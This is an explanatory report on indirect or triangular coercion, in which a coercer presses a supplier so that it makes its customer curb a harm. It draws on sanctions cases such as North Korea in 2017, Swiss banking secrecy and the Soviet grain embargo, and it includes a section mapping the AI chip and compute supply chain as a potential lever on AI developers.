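# Using Leverage over a Supplier to Make Its Customer Curb a Harm

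## How pressure on a supplier is meant to reach its customer

An actor that wants to stop a harm may have no leverage over the party causing it, but some over a supplier of something that party needs. It can then press the supplier to make further supply depend on better conduct. Political scientists call such tactics indirect, triadic or triangular coercion. Governments have tried them on armed groups, banks and each other. Some people now propose using them on companies that build artificial intelligence, since they depend on a few firms for their chips.

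American policy towards North Korea in 2017 shows this structure. North Korea tested two intercontinental missiles that July and a nuclear device in September. President Trump threatened "fire and fury" in early August, but within about a week his chief strategist, Steve Bannon, said publicly that there was no military solution. The United States also had almost no trade with North Korea that it could withdraw. But China accounted for 90 percent of North Korea's trade, according to the Senate Republican Policy Committee (2017). The analysis site 38 North, in *China's Sanctions Enforcement and Fuel Prices in North Korea* (2019), put China's crude oil deliveries at around 520,000 tons in an average year, a good part of it probably on easy terms.

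So the United States put pressure on China. The secretaries of defence and state, Mattis and Tillerson (2017), in *We're Holding Pyongyang to Account*, asked China and Russia to stop providing the regime with "economic lifelines". In September the Treasury secretary, Steven Mnuchin, threatened to shut China out of the dollar system if it did not enforce the United Nations sanctions it had backed, as Fox Business reported in *U.S. Threatens China Over North Korea Sanctions*. On 21 September Trump signed the White House's *Executive Order 13810* (2017), which let the Treasury close the American accounts of any foreign bank that knowingly handled significant North Korean trade. Foreign banks use these "correspondent accounts" to make payments in dollars, and few large banks can do without them.

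Mnuchin told reporters that day that a bank could do business with the United States or with North Korea, but not both (White House, *Press Briefing Treasury Secretary Steven Mnuchin*, 2017). He denied that the order singled out China, though he had called the governor of China's central bank that morning to warn him about it. Penalties like these, imposed on third parties for dealing with a sanctioned target, are called secondary sanctions.

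In this episode the United States is the *coercer*, the actor that wants the harm reduced and applies the pressure. China is the *supplier*. North Korea is the *customer*, the party that uses the resource and whose conduct the coercer wants to change. ("Customer" is a generous word for a state that may not pay full price for its oil, but it keeps the dependence in view.)

The coercer can also want different things from the customer. *Deterrence* aims to keep someone from doing something they have not yet done. *Compellence*, a term from the economist Thomas Schelling's work in the 1960s, aims to make someone stop or change what they are already doing. Scholars of coercion generally think compellence is harder, partly because the target has to back down publicly. In *denial*, the supplier withholds a resource so that the harm becomes impossible, whatever the customer decides.

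American officials wanted both denial and compellence. Mnuchin presented the order as a way to cut off funding for the weapons programme, which is denial. He also said the objective was an end to missile tests and the surrender of nuclear weapons, which is compellence because only a decision in Pyongyang could bring it about. Pressure can achieve one without the other. A partial fuel shortage might persuade a government to stop testing even though it could still continue. If a government values its weapons more than its economy, a near-total shortage might slow the programme without changing its mind.

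### Borrowing the supplier's leverage

Sobelman (2023) opens *Re-conceptualizing triangular coercion in International Relations* with the North Korean episode and reduces cases like it to vulnerability, resilience and leverage. A party is vulnerable to another when the other can hurt it in ways it cannot easily escape, and resilient when it can absorb or avoid the harm. Leverage is the ability to use a vulnerability to change what someone does. All three describe a relationship between two parties, so the same country can be resilient towards one and vulnerable towards another. North Korea, for example, was resilient towards the United States and vulnerable towards China.

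A coercer facing a resilient target looks for a third party to which the target is vulnerable and over which the coercer has leverage. The third party may have no quarrel with the target, so the coercer has to create one, manipulating the third party into what Sobelman calls "a clash of interests with the target". Before the American threats of 2017, for example, China could keep both its trade with North Korea and its access to dollars. The threats put that access at risk for as long as the trade continued. American officials also pointed to the danger of war. Sobelman recounts that Senator Lindsey Graham reported Trump as saying any war would kill people "over there". Graham added that if he were China, he would believe it and do something.

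Pressure therefore has to work first on the supplier and then on its customer, and either step can fail even if the other would work. China might prefer to bear American penalties, or it might squeeze North Korea and North Korea might put up with it. A supplier may also have leverage that it is unwilling to use. The economist Marcus Noland told PolitiFact that China could bring North Korea to its knees if it wanted to, but had been unwilling, perhaps for fear of destabilising the regime. A supplier that does agree to help can still limit what it will do. When China voted for new United Nations sanctions in August 2017, it declared that it did not intend to hurt trade in food or humanitarian aid. In *US Talks to China about North Korea, But Does Not Listen*, the Union of Concerned Scientists accused American policymakers of ignoring this position.

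Sobelman illustrates the model with one failure, Israel's attempts in the 1990s to make Lebanon rein in Hezbollah, and two successes: Nazi Germany's use of Britain and France against Czechoslovakia in 1938, and the Soviet Union's use of the United States against Israel in 1973. The model is good at sorting such cases but probably less good at predicting them, unless someone measures vulnerability beforehand, for example by the share of fuel that comes from one source or the months of stock in hand. Otherwise, one can explain any failure afterward by saying that the target was resilient.

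### Host states, suppliers and hostages

Much of the research on three-party coercion concerns states that shelter armed groups. *Triadic Coercion* (Pearlman and Atzili, 2018) studies seventy years of Israeli pressure on states that harboured or aided Israel's nonstate opponents. It concludes that the strategy can succeed only against a strong host regime. According to Northwestern University's summary of the book (*Northwestern author illuminates an evolving feature of the international security landscape*), acting against an armed group takes political cohesion and institutional capacity, so a weak host may be unable to comply even if it wants to.

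A supplier state usually has an easier job than a host state. China's state oil company, for example, can send less crude to North Korea without policing anybody. The difference shrinks when goods and money move through private traders, because the supplier state then needs some of the host state's ability to police people. In 2017, American officials complained that China had not shut down the networks financing the North Korean regime.

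In hostage-taking, the target gives in because it cannot bear what the coercer will do to a third party, which itself does nothing to the target. Überbacher and Scherer (2020), in *Indirect Compellence and Institutional Change*, call this "indirect compellence" and trace it through the American campaign against Swiss banking secrecy between 2007 and 2015.

In 1934, Switzerland made it a crime for banks to disclose client data. Swiss law also treated merely failing to declare income as a minor offence, and Swiss authorities did not help foreign prosecutors pursue it. After Bradley Birkenfeld, a former UBS employee, told American authorities about the bank's dealings with American tax evaders, the US Department of Justice demanded the clients' names. UBS could not lawfully hand them over without the Swiss government's permission. The department had no direct power over that government, but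 it could indict the bank, and Swiss officials expected that an indictment alone would put UBS's survival in doubt.

Hans-Rudolf Merz, the finance minister, held out at first. He accepted that the collapse of UBS would be disastrous but did not believe that Washington would bypass the legal-assistance agreement between the two countries. In November 2008, while Swiss officials were still reviewing the clients one by one and no file had been delivered, the department indicted Raoul Weil, a member of the bank's top management. A deadline at the end of the year followed. Merz gave way, and from early 2009 about 4,400 client files went to the United States under an emergency decree. UBS got a deferred prosecution agreement and paid a $780 million penalty, according to *The U.S. Tax Program for Swiss banks*.

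A similar sequence began in 2011, with twelve more banks under threat. The Swiss parliament postponed a vote on loosening bank secrecy. The department then indicted Wegelin, the country's oldest bank, which closed within two weeks. Parliament passed the change in March 2012.

Überbacher and Scherer compare the months of resistance in each round with the months of compliance. Most of the policymakers rated the threatened damage as severe throughout, but their views on whether the Americans would inflict it changed. Some members of the nationalist Swiss People's Party came to find the threat credible and still voted no, because they would rather lose a bank than banking secrecy. Threatening a hostage therefore gives a coercer leverage only if the target values the hostage more than what the coercer demands. All of this evidence comes from one dispute, and Überbacher and Scherer built their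 theory from the same two rounds that it explains, so the study is better evidence of how such pressure can work than of how often it does.

China could bargain with Washington over its help, whereas UBS's executives could only plead with ministers, which they did. Überbacher and Scherer contrast this helpless third party with the one familiar from older sociology, a broker whom both sides need and who can demand something in return.

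The same threat can use a bank as a supplier or as a hostage. *Regulatory Territory and General Deterrence Across Borders* (Reuter, Überbacher and Scherer, 2025) traces American power over the Swiss banks to their need for the dollar system, which Mnuchin also threatened to withhold in 2017. If the Treasury threatens a Chinese bank, the bank is a supplier of finance when the aim is to make it drop its North Korean clients, and a hostage when the aim is to make Beijing reduce the flow of oil out of fear for the bank. One order can do both, and *Theorising indirect coercion* (Smetana and Ludvik, 2019) therefore allows for "composite" strategies alongside its hostage-taking and patron-client types.

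The term "triangular" coercion doesn't clarify how the pressure works, because Lieberman and Sobelman define it differently. Lieberman's *Deterrence and Triangular Coercion* uses it for threats against a third party that the opponent cares about, and gives the example of Iran's threats against Gulf states during its 2026 conflict with the United States. Sobelman defines it by the third party's own leverage over the target.

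### Conditional supply and embargo

A willing supplier can put pressure on its customer through *conditional supply*, in which deliveries continue or resume if the customer meets stated requirements. A plain embargo stops deliveries without setting any requirements. It may still limit the harm by denying the customer the resource, but it gives the customer no incentive to reform, because the customer loses the resource either way.

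Russia's dealings with Ukraine show the conditional form, though here the supplier was acting for itself, not for an outside coercer. According to War on the Rocks, Russia cut off Ukraine's gas, restarted exports at high prices, and then agreed to lower them in exchange for a 25-year extension of the lease for its Black Sea Fleet. Ukraine knew what it had to grant to get the lower prices.

The campaign against North Korea fell between an embargo and conditional supply. Mnuchin called on all countries to cut off all trade and financial ties, as in an embargo, but he tied the isolation to an end to the regime's hostile behaviour. Tillerson and Mattis offered talks if North Korea first stopped its threats, nuclear tests and missile launches, as Voice of America reported in *Tillerson and Mattis on North Korea*. They also wrote that the United States had no interest in regime change. This was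 an attempt at *assurance*, a reason for the customer to believe that compliance will restore supply and not just lead to another demand. Without assurance, the customer has little reason to meet the condition. Conditional supply is also an embargo in practice if the customer will never accept the condition, and surrendering a nuclear arsenal may be such a condition.

### The AI supply chain

Artificial intelligence has a longer supply chain than North Korean oil. It starts with equipment makers such as the Dutch company ASML, which builds the machines that print the finest patterns onto silicon. A foundry, most importantly TSMC in Taiwan, uses those machines to manufacture chips to other companies' designs. The chip designer, typically Nvidia, sells the finished processors to a compute provider such as Amazon or Microsoft, which installs thousands of them in data centres and rents out their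 processing capacity, usually called *compute*. Model developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic use compute to train and run AI models. Users, who may be individuals, companies or governments, send requests to the models. Every firm between the equipment maker and the user is a customer of the one before it and a supplier of the one after it.

This makes the word "provider" confusing. Suppose a government wants a developer to stop training a dangerous model, and presses the company that rents it computing capacity. The compute provider is the supplier, and the developer is the customer whose conduct is at issue. Now suppose the government objects that compute providers rent chips to anyone who pays, without checking who they are. It might press Nvidia to sell only to compute providers that check who their renters are. The compute provider is now the customer. The European Union's AI Act also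 uses "provider" for the company that develops an AI model or system and puts it on the market, which in the chain above is usually the developer. The roles of supplier and customer depend on whose behaviour the coercer objects to, so the same company can be a supplier under one rule and a customer under another.

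## Why a supplier would agree to cut off a customer

A supplier usually gains nothing by cutting off a customer. It loses the sale, and the harm it helps to stop may be somebody else's problem. The coercer therefore has to make continued supply cost the supplier more than it earns. A crude condition, made up here as a simplification and not taken from the literature, shows what that takes. The supplier obeys if

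p × T ≥ R

where T is the loss the coercer can impose on the supplier, p is the chance that the coercer discovers disobedience and punishes it, and R is the profit the supplier forgoes by dropping the customer.

Suppose keeping the customer is worth 50 to the supplier (R) and the chance of being punished for selling is 0.6 (p). The coercer threatens a tariff that would cost the supplier 40. The expected loss is 0.6 × 40, or 24, so the supplier keeps selling. Better surveillance wouldn't help, because even a certain loss of 40 is less than 50. The coercer could instead make a *joint threat*, in which a single sale would trigger the tariff, the calling in of a loan at a cost of 35, and the withdrawal of a technology licence worth 50. The total threatened loss (T) rises to 125 and the expected loss to 75, so the supplier drops the customer. It would do so as long as p stayed above 0.4.

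The supplier may doubt that the coercer will notice the sale, or that it will act if it does. A 75 percent chance of noticing, multiplied by an 80 percent chance of then acting, gives the 0.6 above. Swiss resistance over bank secrecy weakened as policymakers came to believe that the Americans would act. A threat to cancel both a loan and a licence may be less believable than a threat to cancel one, because carrying it out would hurt the coercer's own firms too. Past leniency can also make a threat less believable. Wei (2023), in *Strategic Third-Party Actors in Economic Sanctions*, suggests that when the United States waives sanctions, it may be signalling that it is unwilling to enforce them. One of her examples is the Biden administration's waiver for Nord Stream AG, the Russian-owned company behind the Nord Stream 2 gas pipeline.

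The supplier must also believe that complying will spare it from punishment. If it sees a 25 percent chance of being punished even after it complies, disobeying raises that chance by only 35 percentage points. The joint threat is then worth only 43.75, and the supplier keeps selling.

### Linking several threats

*A Framework for Geoeconomics* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) bases a theory of state power on joint threats. The coercer is a "hegemon", a country that can coordinate its own companies and, through them, companies abroad. The theory starts from the ordinary commercial problem that a seller cannot always rely on a court to make a foreign buyer pay.

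In each period of the model, a firm orders inputs, the sellers deliver, and the firm then either pays or keeps the goods without paying in full. A seller's only protection is to refuse all future orders from a firm that has cheated it. Economists call this a *trigger strategy*. The firm pays if

θ × bill ≤ β × (value of keeping all its sellers − value of losing this one)

Here θ is the share of the bill that the firm could get away with not paying, and β discounts future profits to today's money. Sellers can also work out how large an order would make cheating worthwhile, so they refuse any order that large.

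Suppose an engineering company borrows from an American bank and buys parts from an American manufacturer. Future loans are worth 60 to the company and future parts 100 (the numbers are invented). It pays for parts up front, but no court could make it repay the bank. The company wants to borrow 90. If the bank acts alone, it will lend no more than 60, because beyond that the company would do better to default and give up future loans. But suppose the American government arranges for the manufacturer to stop selling to the company if it defaults. The company would then lose both loans and parts, worth 160 in total, by defaulting, so the bank can safely lend 90.

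So the threat makes the company better off, at least at first, because the bank now has reason to believe the company's promise. If the extra 30 of borrowing raises the company's profit by 12, the government can demand something in return, such as an end to sales to a customer it objects to. The company will agree if this costs it 10 and refuse if it costs 15. This limit is called the *participation constraint*, which requires that the company do at least as well by accepting the American terms as by refusing them. Clayton and colleagues prove that a hegemon never loses by linking every threat it can, since a bigger joint threat leaves more room for demands.

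They call the largest cost that the hegemon can make a target accept its *Micro-Power* over that target. In this example it is 12. Micro-Power is greatest where the hegemon controls inputs that are valuable, widely used and hard to replace. Controlling several inputs together can give it more power than controlling each one separately. A country with one variety of natural gas has little power because buyers can switch to another, but a joint threat covering all varieties would be very strong.

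In the basic model, a company that refuses the American terms goes back to borrowing 60. An extension in the paper's appendix lets the hegemon cut off companies that refuse, which makes refusal worse and so lets the hegemon demand more. The extension seems closer to the Treasury's 2017 order on North Korea, because Mnuchin was threatening to take away accounts that foreign banks already had, not offering them better credit. T in the simple condition above is this kind of loss.

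In the model, a hegemon can make demands only of its own firms and of foreign firms that buy from them. It can affect a customer further down the chain only by changing what a firm in between does.

### How secondary sanctions work

A European bank that finances Iranian trade may be obeying every law that applies to it. The United States cannot prosecute the bank under European law, but it can bar it from doing business with American banks. Clayton and colleagues use the participation constraint to explain that such banks comply with American secondary sanctions because their American business is worth more to them than the clients they have to drop.

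Secondary sanctions probably work best on companies that hardly need the sanctioned customer. Suppose a large bank earns $2 from Iranian clients for every $500 it earns from business that needs access to dollars. If punishment would end the dollar business, a 0.4 percent chance of it is enough to make the bank drop the clients. The Treasury can therefore get such a bank to comply without catching many offenders. A small bank with no dollar business has almost nothing to lose, and it might even specialise in the clients that larger banks turn away.

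The United States has used the same method outside banking. The Helms-Burton Act of 1996 penalised foreign companies that invested in Cuba, and the Iran and Libya Sanctions Act of the same year targeted foreign firms that invested in Iran's energy sector. The European Union and Japan protested against the Iran law. According to *Bargaining, Enforcement, and Multilateral Sanctions* (Drezner 2000), the law still helped to deny Iran any appreciable amount of capital from foreign suppliers, but Iran did not change its foreign policy.

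The amount a supplier loses by meeting a demand can be very different from what the demand is worth to the coercer. The bank in the example gives up 2 by complying. If many banks comply, Iran's government budget and military may suffer, and the United States may value that at far more than the banks lose. Clayton and colleagues use *Macro-Power* for the value a hegemon gets from the actions it demands. A hegemon gets the most from its limited Micro-Power by demanding actions that are important to it and that the supplier loses little by taking.

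### When one firm's exit moves the others

Clayton and colleagues' main example of Macro-Power is the American campaign against Huawei, the Chinese maker of telecommunications equipment. The United States pressed European governments and firms to stop using Huawei's networks, which it thought could be used for spying or military purposes. It made this demand of buyers, not suppliers. The formal model also mostly restricts what firms buy, though Clayton and colleagues note that it could be extended to restrict what firms sell.

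They assume that such equipment is more useful to each firm when more firms use it, partly because networks have to work together. If the United States makes some firms give it up, the equipment becomes less useful to others, including firms the United States cannot threaten. Those firms then use less of it, which makes it less useful still.

The size of this effect depends on how strongly each firm responds to the rest. Suppose a 10 percent cut by the firms under pressure leads directly to a 4 percent cut by the others, and every cut by these others prompts a further cut among themselves one-fifth as large. The others' cuts then total 4 × (1 + 0.2 + 0.04 + …), or 5 percent. Clayton and colleagues use a matrix version of this sum, a generalised Leontief inverse, to trace such effects through a network of industries and prices.

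So the United States should press harder on the firms it can reach than their own use of Huawei would justify. Each firm that drops Huawei also makes refusal less attractive to those still deciding, so the campaign gets easier as it goes on. But Clayton and colleagues chose their assumptions to illustrate the mechanism and didn't measure how much European decisions affected anyone else's. Their example shows why Washington might have pushed so hard, but not how well the pressure worked.

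It also holds prices constant, which would be wrong for many goods. When one supplier of grain or oil stops selling to a customer, the customer may offer the remaining suppliers a higher price, which gives them a reason to keep selling.

### Suppliers that agree and then go back

After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, President Carter stopped American grain sales to it. Drezner recounts that eight days later the other main exporters, including Canada, Australia and Argentina, pledged to limit their own sales and not to exploit the embargo. Within days, the Soviet Union offered Argentina 25 percent above the market price. Argentina withdrew from the pledge, and in April 1980 it signed a five-year supply agreement. Australia and then Canada also began selling more. The Soviet Union imported a record 31 million metric tons of grain that year, and President Reagan lifted the American embargo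 three months after taking office.

Drezner calls it *backsliding* when a government openly reverses its decision to take part in sanctions. He distinguishes it from *sanctions-busting* by private traders, who keep selling even though their government forbids it. Earlier research had found that sanctions with more international support were not more successful, and either behavior could explain why. Drezner tested both explanations on a standard collection of sanctions cases from 1914 to 1990. He also tested whether the bargaining explained the finding, for instance because countries build coalitions only for disputes in which the target would never give way. He found little support for the bargaining explanation.

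Drezner found that coalitions without the backing of an international organisation won smaller concessions than countries acting alone. He found little sign that smuggling explained this, because sanctions still hurt targets more when more countries cooperated. The average cost to the target rose from about 1 percent of national income when the main sanctioning country acted alone to 3.6 percent when cooperation was significant. He concludes that targets expect these coalitions to break up and wait for it to happen.

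In Drezner's regression on the size of concessions, support from an international organisation reversed the link between cooperation and concessions. Without that support, each step up a four-level scale of cooperation lowers the predicted outcome by 0.594 points on the model's internal scale, while with it each step raises the outcome by 0.321 points. But the backed cases start 1.396 points lower, an estimate too imprecise to distinguish from zero. Taken at face value, these numbers put a backed coalition ahead of a country acting alone only at the top two levels of cooperation.

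The regression also holds the target's economic cost constant, so it leaves out any concessions a coalition wins by raising that cost. Drezner's other estimates allow a rough correction. Each step up in cooperation adds about 0.7 percentage points to the target's costs, which corresponds to about 0.15 on the concessions scale. That offsets only a quarter of the 0.594, so the finding still holds.

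The data are the weaker point. Only 10 of the 110 episodes had significant cooperation, and only 24 had an organisation's backing. Organisations may also prefer to back coalitions that were likely to hold anyway. Drezner's measure of cooperation records what governments promised at the start, so he infers backsliding mostly from the pattern of outcomes and from cases like the grain embargo. Still, the logic fits the supplier's condition. Nobody threatened Argentina with a serious loss, so T was close to zero, and the Soviet offer raised R.

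An organisation can make a supplier more willing to cut off a customer without relying much on punishment. It gives members a place to reassure each other, and it gives governments a mandate to cite against lobbies at home. In 1993 and 1994 Japan was reluctant to impose sanctions on North Korea without the United Nations, partly because Japanese political parties had embarrassing financial links to an association of Korean residents. A United Nations decision would have made it easier for the government to act despite those links. Threats to punish members that desert a coalition are harder to make credible. The coalition wants everyone to believe it will carry them out, but once a member has left, punishing it means starting another economic dispute. Economists call this problem time inconsistency.

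States that never join sanctions can do as much damage to them as states that leave. When Western governments sanctioned Russia in 2022, China and India kept buying its oil and got it cheaply. In Wei's model, a government is less likely to impose sanctions at all if a third state will undermine them for geopolitical reasons or retaliate in another policy area. The record may therefore leave out cases in which outsiders would have replaced the lost trade, because nobody tried sanctions. Wei describes her statistical test of the model as indirect.

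### The coercer's own firms

A coercer often has to control suppliers at home as well. *When Are Sanctions Effective?* (Bapat and Kwon 2015) models how strictly it will enforce sanctions on them. Strict enforcement hurts the target more, but it can also shift market share from the coercer's own firms to foreign rivals. American grain farmers lost sales in 1980 while the Soviet Union imported more grain than ever. A government worried about such losses has a reason to announce sanctions and enforce them loosely, and a target that knows this has less reason to give in.

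Clayton and colleagues get a related result. In their model, a hegemon restricts domestic firms less severely than foreign ones when the benefit to itself is the same, because it counts domestic profits as its own. It may still restrict domestic firms, as the United States does when it subsidises its semiconductor industry but forbids companies such as Nvidia and Intel to sell to certain Chinese sectors.

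Foreign suppliers can see how a coercer treats its own firms. If the coercer lets those firms keep selling to the customer, a foreign supplier may reasonably suspect that the campaign is about market share. The supplier may also conclude that the coercer won't enforce the rules against anyone.

### Paying the supplier instead

A coercer can also pay a supplier for obeying. A payment of C changes the simple condition to p × T + C ≥ R. The tariff threat that failed earlier was worth 24 against an R of 50, so a payment of 26 would close the gap. This assumes the coercer can see whether the supplier has obeyed before paying. If the coercer pays in advance and can reclaim the money only when it catches the supplier cheating, the condition becomes p × (T + C) ≥ R, and the required payment rises to just over 43.

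Governments have paid other states to join sanctions. When the United States assembled the coalition against Iraq after the invasion of Kuwait, it forgave large debts, and Drezner mentions payments to Jordan, Turkey and other states bordering Iraq that took part in the sanctions. A payment costs the government most when it works, whereas a threat that works requires little spending because the government never has to carry it out. Paying can also lead suppliers that would have helped for nothing to ask for money.

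Wei models how much a partner would want in return for helping. The coercer and the partner each have an ideal outcome on some issue, and each one's loss is the square of the distance between the result and that ideal. The coercer offers the partner a payment and proposes a demand for both to make of the target. If the partner refuses, the coercer continues alone with a smaller chance of success.

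Suppose the present situation is at 0 and the coercer wants to move it to 1. The coercer has a 10 percent chance of succeeding alone and a 60 percent chance with the partner, whose economic cost of joining is 0.2. These figures and the results are illustrative, and the results leave out the small cost of negotiating.

| What the partner wants | Common demand | Least the partner accepts | Most the coercer would pay |
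|---|---|---|---|
| The coercer's goal (1) | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| No change (0) | 1 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| No change (0) | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.35 |

A partner that shares the goal joins without payment, because a better chance of success is worth more to it than the 0.2. A partner that likes things as they are asks for 0.70, to compensate it both for lost trade and for helping to bring about something it dislikes. That is more than its help is worth. If the coercer halves its demand, the compensation the partner asks for falls by more than the value of its help does, and a deal becomes possible. China may have been in this position over North Korea in 2017. It could support some pressure on the weapons programme, but not pressure that might bring down the regime.

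Wei tested the model's predictions on 533 sanctions cases involving trade. Governments were more likely to form coalitions when a potential partner would add a lot of market power over the target, and less likely when even the closest partner had very different foreign-policy views. She measured those views by votes in the United Nations General Assembly, which reflect attitudes to the American-led order more than to the specific dispute. The model's main predictions did not change when she added secondary sanctions, which let the coercer threaten a reluctant partner.

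### Governments and the firms they must control

A coercer that wins over a supplier's government must still get the firms to comply. The government may fear American penalties and value good relations with Washington, but a trader who sells fuel across the border weighs only the profit against a small chance of arrest. The same policy can therefore give the government enough reason to cut off the customer without giving thousands of traders enough reason to stop selling.

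The United Nations imposed trade sanctions on Yugoslavia in May 1992 and admitted six months later that they weren't working. It then added customs inspectors in Macedonia, a maritime exclusion zone and a freeze on Serbian financial assets. According to one report that Drezner cites, more than a thousand loaded trucks still passed between Macedonia and Serbia in a typical week. Albania had poor relations with the Serbs, but it couldn't stop the traffic across its border either. Smuggling can also weaken a government's commitment to sanctions, because it builds up businesses outside state control, and Drezner argues that this gives the government a reason to make the trade legal again.

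Secondary sanctions avoid part of this problem by threatening firms directly, often against the wishes of their governments. This works best when a few large companies handle most of the supply. A coercer can also use firms to persuade a reluctant government. In one version of Clayton and colleagues' model, China has companies abroad lobby their own governments for a political concession, such as not recognising Taiwan. The companies give the government some of what they gain from Chinese business, and it concedes if this outweighs the political harm of conceding. UBS's pleas to Swiss ministers were a similar case, though UBS was in a less comfortable position.

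### A supplier that needs the customer's money

R is highest for a supplier that depends heavily on the customer it has to drop, such as a chip maker or cloud company with one very large customer. The customer can also raise R, as the Soviet Union did with Argentina. In the example at the start of this section, the joint threat was worth 75 and the forgone profit was 50. If the customer offers terms that raise the supplier's profit to 80, the supplier will keep the customer and risk the punishment. Every competitor that obeys the coercer makes such an offer more likely, because the customer then has fewer other suppliers to buy from.

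Suppliers in this position often ask for exemptions. Wei notes that during the early negotiations over sanctions on Russia in 2022, Italy's exports of luxury goods to Russia and Belgium's imports of Russian diamonds were left out at first. Germany, which depended on Russia for energy, rejected an oil embargo in April but dropped its opposition a month later. Exemptions lower R and can keep a supplier in the coalition, but they also let the customer keep part of what it was supposed to lose.

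A shorter interruption lowers R too. Suppose the supplier earns 10 a year from the customer and values each year's profit at nine-tenths of the previous year's. If the relationship would otherwise have lasted indefinitely, ending it costs the supplier 100, which is more than the joint threat's 75. Suspending it for two years costs 19. So the supplier might agree to conditional supply even if it would defy a permanent embargo, as long as it believes the customer will accept the conditions and come back. If the customer uses the two years to find another source, the supplier loses the full 100.

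## When the threat of losing supply changes the customer's conduct

After a supplier agrees to suspend deliveries, the customer still has to conclude that giving up the harmful conduct would hurt it less than losing the supply. That depends partly on how badly it needs the resource. It also depends on whether it expects to keep the supply if it gives in, a condition coercers tend to neglect.

### What makes a customer dependent

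The economist Albert Hirschman worked out much of the theory in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945), with Nazi Germany's economic pressure on its neighbours in mind. He described an "influence effect", in which a dominant state arranges its trade so that a disruption hurts its partner more than itself (Eichengreen, *Barry Eichengreen explains why a book published in 1945*). Hirschman was less confident than Adam Smith, who had expected free trade to run in so many small channels that no country need worry about losing one (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, *Putting Economics Back Into Geoeconomics*, 2025).

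Hirschman also proposed an index of how concentrated a country's trade is. Its modern form is the sum of the squares of each partner's share. A country that buys 90 percent of its oil from one seller and 10 percent from another scores 0.82, and one that buys half from each scores 0.5. The index doesn't measure whether the country could manage with less oil or quickly find a third seller.

*Power-Dependence Relations*, by the sociologist Richard Emerson (1962), defines one party as more dependent on another the more it wants what the other provides, and less dependent the easier and less costly it is to get it elsewhere. A supplier's power over a customer then equals the customer's dependence on the supplier. Emerson measured this power by how much resistance the supplier could overcome if it tried.

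A supplier and its customer usually depend on each other, and Emerson listed four ways for the weaker party to balance the relationship. A customer can learn to want the resource less or find other sources. It can also make the supplier want more from the relationship, or join with other buyers so that the supplier has nowhere else to sell. He distinguished these from what he called cost reduction, in which the weaker party changes its values so that obeying is less painful. Cost reduction makes a demand easier to bear but leaves the customer just as exposed to later demands.

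### Why dependence may not buy a concession

Wagner's *Economic interdependence, bargaining power, and political influence* (1988) shows that being less dependent on a trading relationship doesn't by itself let one side demand what it likes. Trading economic resources for political concessions has to leave both sides better off than if they had bargained over the economic gains alone. A supplier in a strong bargaining position may already have used it to get a good price.

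In an invented example, an importer gets benefits worth 100 a year from fuel. It depends heavily on the exporter, which has little competition and charges 95, leaving the importer only 5. If the exporter threatens to stop deliveries unless the importer abandons a policy worth 30 to the importer, the importer will give up the fuel, losing 5 rather than 30. The exporter could win the concession by dropping the price to 65, but it would then lose 30 in revenue.

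If the exporter charged only 60, the importer would keep 40, and the same threat would work. But the exporter could instead use that threat to raise its price by 30. The concession therefore still costs the exporter 30 in forgone income, so the exporter will ask for it only if it values the concession at more than 30.

An outside coercer changes this calculation because it values the concession even if the supplier does not. Its threats or payments to the supplier can outweigh the money the supplier could otherwise have extracted from the customer. Russia needed no outside threats or payments in its dealings with Ukraine, because Russia itself wanted the naval lease and gave up some gas revenue to get it. China's cheap oil probably gives it more leverage over North Korea than oil sold at the market price would, because North Korea would lose more if China cut off the supply.

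### When the customer complies

Another crude condition, also made up for this report, describes the customer's choice. Let V be the value of the supply to the customer, net of what it pays, and s the share of that value it could replace from other sources. The customer then loses (1 − s)V if supply is cut off. Let B be its gain from the harmful conduct, q the chance of a cut-off if it refuses to curb that conduct, and a the chance that supply continues if it complies.

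If the customer refuses, it keeps B and expects to lose q(1 − s)V. If it complies, it gives up B and still expects to lose (1 − a)(1 − s)V, because the supplier may cut it off anyway. Complying is the better choice if

(a + q − 1)(1 − s)V ≥ B

The first bracket is how much the customer's own conduct changes its chance of losing supply. In the examples below, the supply is worth 100 (V) and the conduct 30 (B).

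| Share replaceable (s) | Chance of cut-off if it refuses (q) | Chance supply continues if it complies (a) | Left side | Customer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 42 | complies |
| 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 21 | refuses |
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 18 | refuses |
| 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 30 | only just complies |

In the second row, the threat fails because the customer has a new source of supply. In the third row, the threat is as strong as in the first and the customer is just as dependent, but it refuses because it thinks it has only an even chance of keeping the supply if it obeys. A strong threat can therefore fail because the assurance is poor. If the cut-off is certain, as in the fourth row, the threat barely succeeds, and if a fell below 0.5, no increase in q would be enough.

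The coercer could instead threaten a bigger loss. With the poor assurance in the third row, the loss would have to rise from 60 to 100 before the customer complied. Raising a from 0.5 to 0.7 would have the same effect. The coercer could also ask the customer to give up only half of its gain from the conduct, which would lower B to 15, and the customer would then comply in every row.

The condition treats the customer as one calculating party, but a country is not one. V should therefore measure what the country's leaders would lose, and B may include their hold on power. According to Drezner, the sanctions on Iraq after August 1990 cost it roughly half of its pre-war national product, but Saddam Hussein did not give up any Kuwaiti territory until an army drove his troops out. The chances also have to be the customer's own estimates. If the coercer often fails to notice the harm, q is lower.

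### Why strong coercers make poor promises

Schelling, who coined the term compellence, saw that a threat needs a promise. A gunman who threatens to shoot if someone takes another step must also imply "And if you stop I won't". In *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro (2021) argue that later scholars concentrated on the threat and neglected the promise. They think this helps explain why the United States so often fails to coerce much weaker states that can hardly doubt its ability to hurt them.

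Power makes a coercer's threats more believable, but it also makes its promise to leave a compliant target alone less believable, since nothing stops a powerful coercer from making further demands. Cebul and colleagues tested this in a survey experiment with a nationally representative sample of Americans, who read about an invented confrontation with China. The researchers varied China's relative power and whether it had shown restraint in the past. When China was more powerful, respondents found its threats more credible and its assurances less so. A record of restraint made its assurances more credible, and respondents were most willing to accept its demands when they believed both the threats and the assurances. Because the respondents were members of the public imagining a crisis, the experiment is better evidence about how people reason than about what states do.

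*The True Sources of Coercive Leverage*, the conclusion of a book on coercion and nuclear weapons, calls this problem the "assurance dilemma". It gives three ways even a sincere coercer can end up punishing a target that complied. The coercer may threaten the same punishment over several demands, so that meeting one brings no relief. It may lose control of allies or domestic opponents who want more and can punish the target themselves. Or the concession may reveal something, such as a secret weapons site, that leads the coercer to demand more.

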